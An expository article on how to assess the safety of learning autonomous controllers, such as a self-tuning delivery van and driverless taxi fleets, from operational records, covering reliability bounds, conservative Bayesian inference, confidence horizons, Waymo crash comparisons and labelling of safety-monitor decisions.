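# Validating adaptive autonomous systems from operational signals instead of test campaigns

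## Learning controllers, test campaigns and signals from operation

An adaptive autonomous system acts without continuous human control, and its control software changes with experience. Validating it means establishing that it is safe enough for its intended use. Engineers usually do this with a dedicated test campaign, in which they choose conditions, run trials and study the results before release. But the results apply to the software as it was during the trials, and adaptive software may have changed a month later. Ordinary operation also produces data, such as trips without accidents, near misses, human takeovers and readings from inside the controller. Most methods for drawing conclusions about safety from such data come from work on aircraft and road vehicles.

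### A van that retunes its brakes

Control engineers call the system being controlled the plant. For a vehicle, the plant is the machine and its surroundings, such as the brakes, the tyres, the load and a wet road. The controller is the software that turns commands and sensor readings into instructions for the actuators, the parts that move the plant. Sensors then measure what the plant did, and the controller uses this feedback in its next instruction.

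Imagine a self-driving delivery van that retunes its braking from experience. It has a close relative in the literature. Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016), in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, a study from the US Institute for Defense Analyses, describe an aircraft whose brakes overheat on landing and which afterwards brakes more gradually or uses more runway. The van's controller stores one number, $\hat b$, its estimate of how much deceleration each bar of brake pressure produces. To slow down at 3 m/s² it applies a pressure of $3/\hat b$. After every stop it takes the measured deceleration $a$ and the pressure $u$, and moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards what it measured:

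$$\hat b_{\text{new}} = \hat b_{\text{old}} + 0.1\left(\frac{a}{u} - \hat b_{\text{old}}\right)$$

Suppose the estimate is 0.10, which is correct for dry brakes, and then a wet week lowers the true value to 0.08. At the first wet stop, the controller applies 30 bar and gets 2.4 m/s² instead of 3. From 36 km/h, the van needs 20.8 metres to stop instead of 16.7. After twenty wet stops, the estimate is down to about 0.082 and the van brakes almost as intended. On the next dry morning, the controller applies about 36 bar and the van brakes at 3.6 m/s², harder than its designers intended.

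The van is adaptive because it corrects itself using its own results. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), uses this criterion to separate adaptive systems from others. A van that looked up its brake pressure in a table, by load and speed, would also behave differently from one trip to the next, but it would not count as adaptive because engineers would have worked out every entry beforehand. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) covers seven decades of the technique. *From Model-Based and Adaptive Control to Evolving Fuzzy Control* (2025) distinguishes designs that first estimate the plant and then compute the controller from the estimate, as the van's does, from designs that adjust the controller directly from the observed behaviour.

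A fleet can also adapt without any van's software changing while it drives. Each week, the operator retrains the software on the fleet's logs and sends every van the new version. The software is fixed between updates, so engineers can test it like any other program if they have the time. A white paper on software-defined defence, *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), points out that certifying a system from scratch after each patch cannot keep pace with weekly updates. Engineers then face the separate problem of deciding how much of the evidence from the previous version still applies to the new one.

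The difference matters when pooling data. If a thousand vans each retune their own controllers, the controllers soon differ slightly, and a clean record for one is weaker evidence about the others. Fleet updates keep the controllers alike, but a bad update reaches all of them at the same time.

### Chosen conditions and conditions as they come

On a test track, engineers can flood the surface, load a van to its limit, send a dummy pedestrian out twelve metres ahead, and repeat the trial forty times. They know the right response in advance, and nobody gets hurt if the van gets it wrong. They can also concentrate trials on the conditions where they expect trouble. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) notes that repeating identical conditions shows testers little beyond variability, and that a useful series spreads across the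 conditions the system may meet. It estimates that combinations of weather, terrain, clutter, adversaries and teammates could easily number in the billions or trillions. A test campaign therefore covers only a sample of the possible cases, and its value depends on how well that sample is chosen.

Testers can't choose which situations arise in operation, but those situations occur in their true proportions. Engineers call the situations a system meets in use, and how often it meets each, the operational profile. These proportions matter for estimating a failure rate. If half the stops in a test campaign take place on ice, the share that fail must be reweighted to estimate the failure rate in a real town. A demand is an occasion on which the system must act correctly, and can be a trip, a mile or a single decision to brake. Operation also provides millions of demands on the controller currently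 in use.

However, most operational demands are routine, members of the public suffer the consequences of failures, and none of the data exist before release. Routine operation can also make a learning system worse. The Department of Defense notes that a component that keeps learning from common situations may "forget" its training for rare and highly important ones. After two dry years, a van is untested on ice and may handle it worse than when it left the factory. Outsiders also choose some of the inputs. Tate and colleagues describe an adversary who "teaches" a system exploitable habits when little is at stake, then uses them when the stakes are high.

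### Why adaptation strains a campaign

Wilkinson and colleagues point out that an adaptive controller's parameters are real numbers, so even within a narrow range it has infinitely many possible settings, and review, testing and conventional analysis cannot check the requirements at each of them. A tester also needs to know what output to expect. For a fixed controller this follows from the design, but for an adaptive one it also depends on a learned state that the tester generally cannot observe, so predicting performance requires knowing the learning history. The van is an easy case because anyone can read $\hat b$ off the log, but a neural network with thousands of learned weights is harder.

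Testing also changes an adaptive system because, as Tate and colleagues observe, the test inputs themselves cause adaptation. After twenty hard stops on a flooded track, the van has an estimate of 0.082, which it keeps when it leaves the track. Testers can switch the learning off to get a clean baseline, but the result then describes a configuration that no customer will use.

The Department of Defense calls test results for learning systems a "snapshot". Its guidebook gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and then avoids brown surfaces. The change may be barely perceptible, but it could matter a good deal on other brown ground. A test plan written before the vehicle got stuck would be unlikely to include brown ground. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022) makes the more general point that if a system learns from its context of use, there seems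 to be no stable model to test. Tate and colleagues conclude that in practice the test phase may never end.

None of these works recommends giving up on tests. The FAA-sponsored study calls the difficulty of testing "insuperable unless guided by analysis". It mainly advises engineers to confine the learned parameters to a range in which they can prove that the system stays stable, add monitors that detect when the system leaves that range or the proof's assumptions fail, and provide a safe way to recover.

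If a limiter keeps the van's $\hat b$ between 0.07 and 0.11, the worst stop happens when the estimate is at its highest and the brakes are at their weakest. As long as the true value never falls below 0.07, the van decelerates at no less than 3 × 0.07/0.11, or 1.9 m/s², and stops from 36 km/h within about 26 metres, whatever it has learned. This calculation covers every setting in the range, so a campaign can concentrate on the two ends.

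This works because the van has one parameter and simple physics. For more complex controllers, Wilkinson and colleagues knew of no way to sort learned states into a manageable number of classes or measure how much of the learned range a set of tests had covered. They also conceded that when a controller reconfigures itself completely, for example after damage in flight, there may be no sensible limits to impose and no backup to return to.

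Test campaigns are therefore still needed to provide evidence before the first public trip and to produce rare and dangerous cases on demand, neither of which operation can do. However, a campaign cannot describe the current version of a controller that learns in use. Even the braking proof assumes that the true value stays above 0.07, and the fleet's own logs can help to establish whether it does for worn pads in February. Tate and colleagues count a system's operating history in similar contexts as evidence alongside test results, and expect each to inform the other. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), however, reports that traditional approaches often keep evidence from development separate from evidence gathered in use, which leaves a fragmented argument that is hard to maintain as the system evolves.

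### Direct and indirect signals

An operational signal is any quantity that a system records during its normal work. If the harm of interest is a collision, a recorded collision is a direct signal. Every other signal in the log is indirect, because using it to draw conclusions about collisions requires a further assumption, which differs by type of signal.

| Signal | In the van's log | What must hold for it to bear on collisions |
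|---|---|---|
| Accident-free exposure | 10,000 trips and no collision | Future trips, and the future controller, resemble past ones |
| Near misses and human takeovers | A stop with 40 cm to spare; a remote supervisor who hits the brake | These milder events become more frequent when collisions do |
| Internal controller signals | The gap between expected and measured deceleration | The gap widens before braking becomes dangerous |
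| Logs made under another controller | Last month's stops, with the old brake settings | The old controller met the situations, and took the actions, that matter for the new one |

The first row is in the right place, even though a record without accidents may seem to be direct evidence about accidents. When the harm is rare, a good system and a fairly bad one both run for long periods without an accident. Nobody can therefore read off a log the failure rate that matters here, which is the share of demands that would end in failure over a very long run.

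Suppose the van's owner thinks it equally likely that the van has one collision in a million trips or one in 100,000. This belief before the data is the prior. The van then completes 10,000 trips without a collision. The safer van would manage that with a probability of about 99%, the ten-times-worse van with a probability of about 90%. The belief after the data, the posterior, follows from weighing the two:

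$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.990}{0.5 \times 0.990 + 0.5 \times 0.905} \approx 0.52$$

Ten thousand clean trips have moved the owner from 50% to 52%.

People who prefer not to state a prior can instead compute a confidence bound, which is a ceiling on the failure rate calculated by a method that sets it too low in at most, say, 5% of cases. For the same 10,000 trips, the 95% bound is about one collision in 3,300 trips, some 300 times the safer van's rate. Accident-free records can be analysed in much more detail, but a gap of this size is typical.

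Both calculations treat the trips as independent draws from an unchanging profile, with an unchanging controller. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) uses a model of this kind for a vehicle's successive safety decisions and calls the independence assumption approximate at best, because one decision can affect the next. With an adaptive controller, the assumption of an unchanging profile and controller is also in doubt.

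### Three claims about safety

Engineers, companies and regulators can mean quite different things when they say a system "has been validated". The survey *From Machine Learning to Robotics* (2021) defines validating a system's safety as finding no failure after testing it under disturbances, or as the probability of failure being below some threshold, which are two separate claims.

Monitors that run alongside a system mostly support claims such as "no fault has been seen". Such a claim describes the record so far, so it is true of any van that has just entered service, and it depends on who was looking and for what. *CUBICS* (2026) notes that these monitors typically report whether a constraint held, without quantifying confidence in a failure probability.

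A claim that the failure rate is below a bound applies to a particular controller under a particular operational profile, and it needs a numerical bound, a confidence level and a count of demands. A record without failures is neither necessary nor sufficient to support such a claim. A fleet with three collisions in ten million trips has a 95% upper bound of about 0.8 per million, so it meets a target of one per million. A van with 10,000 collision-free trips has made far too few to show that it meets the same target.

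Someone with authority decides whether a system may be used on given roads, at given speeds and in given weather, after considering how bad a failure would be and what would limit the damage. A regulator could accept a failure rate on an industrial estate and refuse the same rate outside a school. Tate and colleagues compare the decision to a driving licence, which reflects enough assurance for its purpose, not proof. Their example is a reconnaissance drone that gets permission first for light winds over flat ground, then for stronger winds or obstacles but not both together, and only later for general use.

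They expect a learning system's licence to limit how much it may learn, and they want the system retested at intervals or when a monitor finds its decisions drifting from the standard its testers set. They suggest that if the new tests narrow its permitted uses, it may be possible to reset the system to the state in which it first entered service. For the van, a reset would restore the estimate of 0.10, which is wrong in a wet week.

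## What a record without accidents shows

The van's 10,000 trips without a collision put a 95% ceiling on its failure rate of about one collision in 3,300 trips. To find such a ceiling, an assessor asks how bad the van could be and still have a reasonable chance of a clean record. Suppose every trip ends in a collision with the same probability $p$, whatever happened on the other trips. The probability of $n$ clean trips is then $(1-p)^n$, which falls as $p$ rises, and the assessor looks for the $p$ that brings it down to 5%:

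$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. A van with a failure rate above $3/n$ would have had more than a 95% chance of a collision by now. The probability that the van's failure rate is below $3/n$ is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe before the first trip. The 3 in the bound rises to 4.7 after one collision and 7.8 after three.

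A target ten times stricter takes ten times as many trips without an accident, which becomes a problem when the harm is rare. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its vehicles do no worse, a company needs $3/(1.09 \times 10^{-8})$, or about 275 million miles without a death. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) takes this figure from a RAND Corporation study and uses it as a reference point. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, according to Strigini's talk on autonomous vehicles, *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*. Even then, the company would only have shown that its vehicles do no worse than the average driver, and that average includes drunk drivers.

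Aviation has a much harder target. US and European rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole operational life of an aircraft type. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) explains that regulators translate this into a probability of one in a billion per flight hour. Under the $3/n$ bound, demonstrating this would take three billion hours without a catastrophic failure, or some 340,000 years for a single aircraft flying continuously. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

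### The infeasibility arguments of 1993

The estimate for the 1,000 aircraft comes from *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), which examines whether anyone could ever confirm that software meets such a target. The paper starts from the premise that if engineers quantify an aircraft's other risks, they have no good reason to exempt its software. Software fails because of design faults, and nobody can assume that a complex program has none.

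They then give the tester the best possible result. The program runs for $t_0$ hours on realistic inputs and never fails. Its failure rate is constant but unknown, and the observer had no opinion about it beforehand, in the sense of treating all rates as equally plausible. On these premises, the probability that the program runs for another $t$ hours without failing is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 hours without an accident, an observer can offer even odds on another 1,000. Even odds on a billion hours require a billion accident-free hours first. An observer who wants even odds on a million hours after testing for only 1,000 must have more or less believed before the test that the system would run that long without an accident.

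Littlewood and Strigini then look for other evidence that could justify such a belief. Developers can fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement in reliability, but later fixes improve it less, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In one command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one.

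A developer's good record gives only limited assurance. If all $n$ earlier products of the same process met the target, and the observer again starts from ignorance, the next one will meet it with a probability of $(n+1)/(n+2)$, which is 92% after ten successes. A mathematical proof covers only a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be inaccurate. The observer can combine all this evidence by using the conclusion from one kind as the prior for the next. Littlewood and Strigini expected this to help, but not enough to close the gap of several orders of magnitude between what testers can show and what the rules require.

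The same year, Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, by calculating how long the tests would take. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight has a mean time to failure of ten billion hours. Ten thousand copies tested in parallel would take 114 years on average to produce the first failure, and such systems are usually too expensive to build more than ten. The tests would still take too long if testers repaired faults and extrapolated from the trend. For one experimental program, the trend suggested that they would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

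Butler and Finelli also considered redundancy, which works well for hardware. In software, three teams write the same program separately, and the system takes a majority vote on each output. Suppose each version fails once in a million executions and the program runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, the voting system fails with a probability of about one in 100 million per hour. If they tend to fail on the same inputs, the probability could be as high as 1%. Testers could only tell these cases apart by observing how often two versions fail together, and in a system that meets its target this happens so rarely that testing would again take thousands of years. In an experiment where failures were frequent enough to count, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini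 suggest that versions fail together because some inputs are hard for everyone.

Butler and Finelli's arithmetic has an exception for slow systems. If a program takes one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing it to the aviation target takes about 16 months. A flight controller takes ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at that rate would be no faster than running it in operation.

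Both arguments concern what anyone can know before a system enters service, when the target failure rate is near one in a billion per hour. UK nuclear guidelines avoided the difficulty by never assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and by relying on separate protection for any further safety required. About 30,000 failure-free demands are enough to support that claim. Road vehicles fall between these two cases. At 25 miles an hour, the death rate with human drivers is about 2.7 in ten million hours, some 270 times the aviation limit. Littlewood and Strigini also accept that very extensive use can show a product to be reliable enough, and that strong prior beliefs would reduce the operating time needed if someone could justify them.

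### Conservative Bayesian inference

Ordinary Bayesian updating requires a prior that assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. An engineer with a verification report and some simulation results has no basis for most of those probabilities and must make them up. When the data contain no failures, these made-up probabilities can determine the result, though they would matter little if the data were plentiful.

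In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then finds the prior consistent with those beliefs that leads to the worst conclusion. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) gave an early version in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, on the grounds that hardly anyone can assert a safety claim with certainty.

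In the main example of Zhao and colleagues, the assessor is 90% confident that a vehicle's death rate is at most $\epsilon = 1.09 \times 10^{-10}$ per mile, a hundredth of the human rate $p$. The assessor wants to become 95% confident that the rate is no worse than $p$. The stated belief leaves open where the other 10% of the probability lies, so the method puts it where it does the most damage. If the vehicle were far more dangerous than a human driver, it would probably have killed someone during the test, so a clean record is strong evidence against that possibility. A vehicle that is only just worse than a human driver is much harder to rule out, and the whole 10% goes there. The 90% goes to $\epsilon$ itself, the highest rate that the stated belief allows. After $n$ miles without a death, the confidence that the vehicle meets the target is at least

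$$\frac{0.9\,(1-\epsilon)^n}{0.9\,(1-\epsilon)^n + 0.1\,(1-p)^n}$$

Setting this to 0.95 and solving for $n$ gives

$$n \approx \frac{\ln\left(19 \times 0.1/0.9\right)}{p-\epsilon} = \frac{0.747}{1.079\times 10^{-8}} \approx 69 \text{ million miles}$$

The 69 million miles is a quarter of the classical figure, but with only 10% prior confidence the same formula gives 476 million. The two methods give the same mileage when prior confidence is about 49%, and an assessor who starts at 95% needs no driving. Most of the reduction therefore comes from the prior, so a reader who doubts the prior has reason to doubt the 69 million figure too.

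The method also can never support a claim better than $\epsilon$, however long the clean record becomes, because the assessor gave no reason to believe in anything better.

A single death changes the calculation drastically. Zhao and colleagues assume that no vehicle can have a death rate below $10^{-15}$ per mile, since tyres burst and engines fail whatever the software does. After a death, the worst case has the 90% probability at that floor instead of at $\epsilon$. A death is almost impossible at such a low rate, so the event counts heavily against the vehicle being one of the safe ones. For the human-level target, their theorem then requires about 1.6 billion miles, compared with 435 million under the classical calculation. This caution is odd, because the assessor never claimed the vehicle was nearly perfect. A company could reduce the effect by justifying a higher floor.

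### Where 90% confidence could come from

No developer has a track record that justifies 90% confidence by itself. Without other evidence, Littlewood and Strigini's formula requires eight successes out of eight, where a success is a vehicle known to be a hundred times safer than human drivers. Establishing that for one vehicle by the classical method would take 27.5 billion clean miles.

Zhao and colleagues put more hope in safety subsystems, which watch for danger and can stop the vehicle. Such a subsystem can be much simpler than the main controller and may need no machine learning, so engineers can verify it by conventional means. An assessor could then check what share of similar subsystems, verified in a similar way, later proved free of dangerous faults, and could also consider results from simulated driving. The limiter on the van's brake estimate is an example, although it covers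 only braking.

This could work for a vehicle in a mine or a factory, where little happens that the designers did not plan for, but it is much less convincing on public roads. Bishop and colleagues point out that dangerous situations in traffic can be hard to detect and escape, and that a company also has to get its passengers to their destination in a reasonable time. Strigini adds that a safety monitor's value depends on which dangerous states the main controller gets into. If the controller keeps learning after release, someone has to argue that the learning does not make the monitor less effective.

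Careful development is no guarantee either. Bishop and colleagues recall that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Strigini says that the very strong prior claims needed to make up for limited road testing are "not commonly believable as of now".

### The confidence horizon

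Bishop and colleagues ask how likely a mishap is over a limited amount of future operation, because an operator deciding whether to run a fleet next year doesn't need a failure rate for all time. The confidence horizon is the amount of operation for which the probability of no mishap stays above a chosen level.

The assessor supplies one number, $P$, the prior probability that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. If it does have such a fault, its failure rate is some unknown $q$. The system has already completed $T$ demands without a mishap, and the operator wants to run it for $kT$ more. Write $x = (1-q)^T$ for the probability that a faulty system would have come through the first $T$ demands unharmed. It would then survive the next $kT$ with probability $x^k$. Given the clean record, the probability of a mishap in the next $kT$ demands is at most

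$$\max_{0<x<1} \frac{(1-P)\,x\,(1-x^k)}{P+(1-P)\,x}$$

Suppose the van's owner is 90% confident that it has no such fault and wants to run it five times as long as before. With $P = 0.9$ and $k = 5$, the chance of an accident in that next period is at most 6%. The maximum occurs at $x \approx 0.69$, so the worst fault is one that had a 69% chance of causing no accident so far. A more serious fault would probably have caused one already, and a milder fault would be less likely to cause one in the next period.

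An observer who treats all failure rates as equally plausible would put the chance of a mishap over the same period at five in six. Nearly all of the difference comes from $P$. With no record at all, the 90% prior alone would keep the risk below 10%, so the clean record has lowered the worst case by only four percentage points. Bishop and colleagues give the prior confidence that an operator needs for other horizons:

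| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | Prior needed for 90% confidence of no mishap | Prior needed for 95% | Prior needed for 99% | Calendar time for a steadily growing fleet, as a multiple of the past period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 26% | 50% | 86% | 0.10 |
| Equal | 67% | 82% | 96% | 0.41 |
| 3 times | 80% | 90% | 98% | 1.00 |
| 5 times | 84% | 92% | 98% | 1.45 |
| 10 times | 86% | 93% | 99% | 2.32 |

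The top row is the most useful for a new system. An operator who sees only a 50% chance that the system is free of faults can still be 95% confident that it will run without an accident for a further period a fifth as long as the record, and can then decide again with more data. Predictions far beyond the record depend almost entirely on the prior.

The worst case here differs from the one behind the 69-million-mile figure, which put the doubtful vehicle's rate just above the target. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim. Zhao and colleagues warn that an assessor who uses the worst-case prior for one claim to support another will be too optimistic.

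A growing fleet uses up its horizon faster. If the number of vans stays constant, five times the operation takes five times as long. But if the factory adds the same number of vans every month, total operation grows with the square of time. After a period $t$, the horizon $h$ in calendar time satisfies

$$(t+h)^2 = (k+1)\,t^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad h = \left(\sqrt{k+1}-1\right)t$$

For $k = 5$ this is $1.45t$, so one year without accidents supports about another 17 months instead of five years. The production rate doesn't matter as long as it is steady. If the factory doubles its output after five years, the horizon immediately drops from 7.2 years to 5.8.

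An operator can use this to plan a launch. In one example from Bishop and colleagues, five vehicles run for two years, and then ten new ones enter service every month. With a prior of 0.92, the horizon drops to 10 months when production starts. If the operator adds only three vehicles a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months.

This reasoning assumes a real chance that the system has no dangerous fault, which is hard to believe of a complex controller built on machine learning. Bishop and colleagues suggest replacing "no fault" with "a failure rate too low to matter over the period in question". Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that a test vehicle has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, and wants 90% confidence that it will have no accident. The method allows the vehicle to drive up to three times further than the distance it has already covered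 without an accident. Over the first million kilometres, a failure rate that low adds at most one percentage point to the risk, so treating it as zero is accurate enough for a pilot, though not for a mass-market fleet.

A single accident also reduces the confidence to zero, because it disproves the claim that the system has no fault. The authors think this is reasonable early on. If the target is one serious accident in 100 million kilometres, an accident in the first 100,000 is cause for alarm. Later, dropping the confidence to zero is too harsh, since even a vehicle that exactly meets the target has about a 10% chance of an accident in its first 10 million kilometres.

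The model also requires that neither the system nor its use changes, so the "no fault" claim for a learning controller has to cover every state the controller may reach by learning. How much the record of earlier versions should count is a separate question. Salako and Muhammad note that even slight dependence between outcomes can alter the results considerably.

### What driverless fleets have recorded

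Robotaxi companies drive far more miles than any test campaign because they drive them while selling rides. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. By the end of 2025, it had driven 170.7 million such miles in four of those areas, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

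Waymo compares its crashes with a human benchmark based on police reports and mileage data. The benchmark covers passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. The crash counts below are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals are calculated with the exact Poisson method Waymo uses for its own crash rates, as if the benchmark were known exactly.

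| Outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

Chance alone cannot explain differences this large, but a poor benchmark could distort them, and the intervals don't account for that. Waymo adjusts the human injury crash rate upward because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. The advantage has lasted as the fleet has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an 80% reduction in injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles. The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo's figures show 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but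 only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, made its own comparison in July 2026. Companies must report even minor contacts to the federal government, so IIHS kept only the crashes it judged an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. These made up 22% of 736 reports from automated vehicles, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate is 68% lower, with a 95% interval of about 60% to 76%, based on roughly 64 crashes and again treating the human rate as exact.

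Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* cites a comparison over 25.3 million miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than among human drivers.

Results for single cities are less settled. The IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, where Waymo's own figures show 90% fewer injury crashes. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they count different kinds of crash, cover different periods and use different benchmarks. Still, the gap is a good reason not to apply an overall percentage to a particular city. In Austin, the IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small. The results also don't extend to other companies, which don't have to publish comparable mileage.

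The $3/n$ bound applies to the cities where Waymo has had no serious-injury crash. In Los Angeles, 67.1 million miles give a 95% bound of 0.045 crashes per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Austin, the bound of 0.14 is only slightly below the human rate of 0.17. In Atlanta, 8.6 million miles give a bound of 0.35 against a human rate of 0.22, so the absence of crashes there does not yet show that Waymo is safer than human drivers. Human drivers would average about two such crashes over the same distance, and could have none by chance.

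Evidence is limited for both the least and the most severe collisions. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile an hour. Waymo says nobody can yet estimate with much certainty how often human drivers have such collisions, because people seldom report them.

Waymo's fleet has not driven far enough to show that its death rate is lower than that of human drivers. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) made this point about the fleet's first 7 million miles, and it still holds at 271 million. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance. Even if Waymo had had none, the 95% upper bound on its death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the same as the human average.

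The record does include a death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, published by the news site Tucson.com, describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle, fell into the road and died after an oncoming car hit him and drove off. The benchmarks count crashes regardless of fault, so including this one raises the bound to at least 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles. The national rate is also an imperfect comparison, because it includes rural roads and freeways. With one death, the classical method requires 435 million miles to show that the fleet matches the national rate. At its early 2026 pace, the fleet would reach that distance during 2027. However, the calculation assumes the same controller throughout, and manufacturers keep updating theirs.

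## What the operating log has to record

The calculations so far need only the number of demands and the number of failures. Crashes are easy to count because somebody notices them. Most of a controller's decisions go unnoticed, so someone has to go through the log and work out which were right.

Salako and Muhammad study this problem for a safety monitor, a program that checks each action the main controller proposes and allows or blocks it. The monitor fails when it blocks a safe action (a false alarm) or allows a dangerous one (a miss). Each decision is one demand, and the monitor's failure rate is the false-alarm rate plus the miss rate.

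### Labelling a blocked action

For each decision, the log must record the monitor's inputs (such as the vehicle's speed and its distance from other road users), its decision, the driving conditions and the software version. Salako and Muhammad sort decisions into narrow groups, such as those made in dry daytime city driving at junctions with traffic lights, at 10 to 15 m/s, under version 5.2.

The log also has to record the version of the main controller, because it determines which actions the monitor has to check. Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a car with both parts and found that further training could make the car less safe even when it made the controller safer, because improving the controller can make the monitor less effective. For a van that learns as it drives, the log needs the brake estimate $\hat b$ at every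 stop as well as the version number.

An assessor then labels each decision, using a rule fixed in advance for what counts as dangerous. The next few seconds of the recording usually show whether the monitor was right to allow an action, but they can't show what a blocked action would have led to. If the van brakes for a cyclist at the kerb and the cyclist stays put, the log looks the same whether the cyclist was about to pull out or was waiting for a friend.

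| Monitor's decision | Right decision | Label | Basis for the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Allow | Correct | What happened next |
| Allow | Block | Miss | What happened next |
| Block | Block | Correct | Reconstruction |
| Block | Allow | False alarm | Reconstruction |

Even the first two rows need a reconstruction if the monitor allows an action and then blocks the next one before any consequences appear.

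Waymo's engineers faced the same difficulty when safety drivers took over from the software. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how they reconstructed what would have happened without the takeover. They simulated the next few seconds with the software version that had been driving, and checked whether the car's simulated path overlapped anyone's recorded path. An overlap did not prove that there would have been a collision. If the software would have slowed down and the safety driver didn't, the driver behind had no reason to brake in the recording, but would probably have braked if the software had stayed in control. The engineers therefore replaced the recorded movements of such road users with a model of how people react.

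Of the 47 contacts reported over 6.1 million miles, 29 happened only in simulation. The simulation model gives one fixed reaction to each situation, although the engineers acknowledge that a small difference in reaction time can determine whether two vehicles touch. They call the simulations "informative, but not definitive". Salako and Muhammad treat every label as correct, so labelling errors add to the uncertainty in their results.

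### One failure, with and without its type

In the main example, an assessor is 90% confident that the monitor fails at most 1.09 times in ten billion decisions, and certain that neither type of failure is rarer than one in $10^{15}$. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has worked out what they would mean in collisions. The monitor then makes about $9 \times 10^{11}$ decisions without a failure. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) then lets the assessor be 95% confident that the failure rate is less than 1% above the target. So far it makes no difference whether the log records failure types, because there are no failures to classify.

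Then the monitor gives one false alarm, and confidence drops. If the log records only "one failure", the monitor needs about $9 \times 10^9$ further correct decisions to bring confidence back to 95%. If the log also records the type of failure, the monitor needs about $10^{13}$. A thousand vans driving day and night, with monitors that decide ten times a second, would take eleven days to reach the first number and more than thirty years to reach the second.

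CBI compares two monitors, one that just meets the target and one that is just worse than the bound. Without types, their failure rates differ by less than 1%, so the two are almost equally likely to produce a single failure. By the formula, that failure lowers confidence from 95% to 94.96%.

With types, the assessor's beliefs allow a much less favourable comparison. The good monitor's failures could be almost all misses, with a false alarm only once in $10^{15}$ decisions, while the bad monitor's failures could be almost all false alarms. A false alarm is then about 110,000 times more likely from the bad monitor, and confidence falls to about 0.02%. If $n_1$ is the number of decisions before the failure, $b$ the bound and $l$ the lowest possible false-alarm rate, the number of further correct decisions needed is

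$$n_2 \approx n_1\,\frac{\ln(b/l)}{0.747} \approx 15.5\,n_1$$

The 0.747 is the same constant as in the 69-million-mile calculation. The exact value of $l$ matters less than one might expect. Even if the assessor could justify a floor ten thousand times higher, at $10^{-11}$, the monitor would still need about $3 \times 10^{12}$ further decisions.

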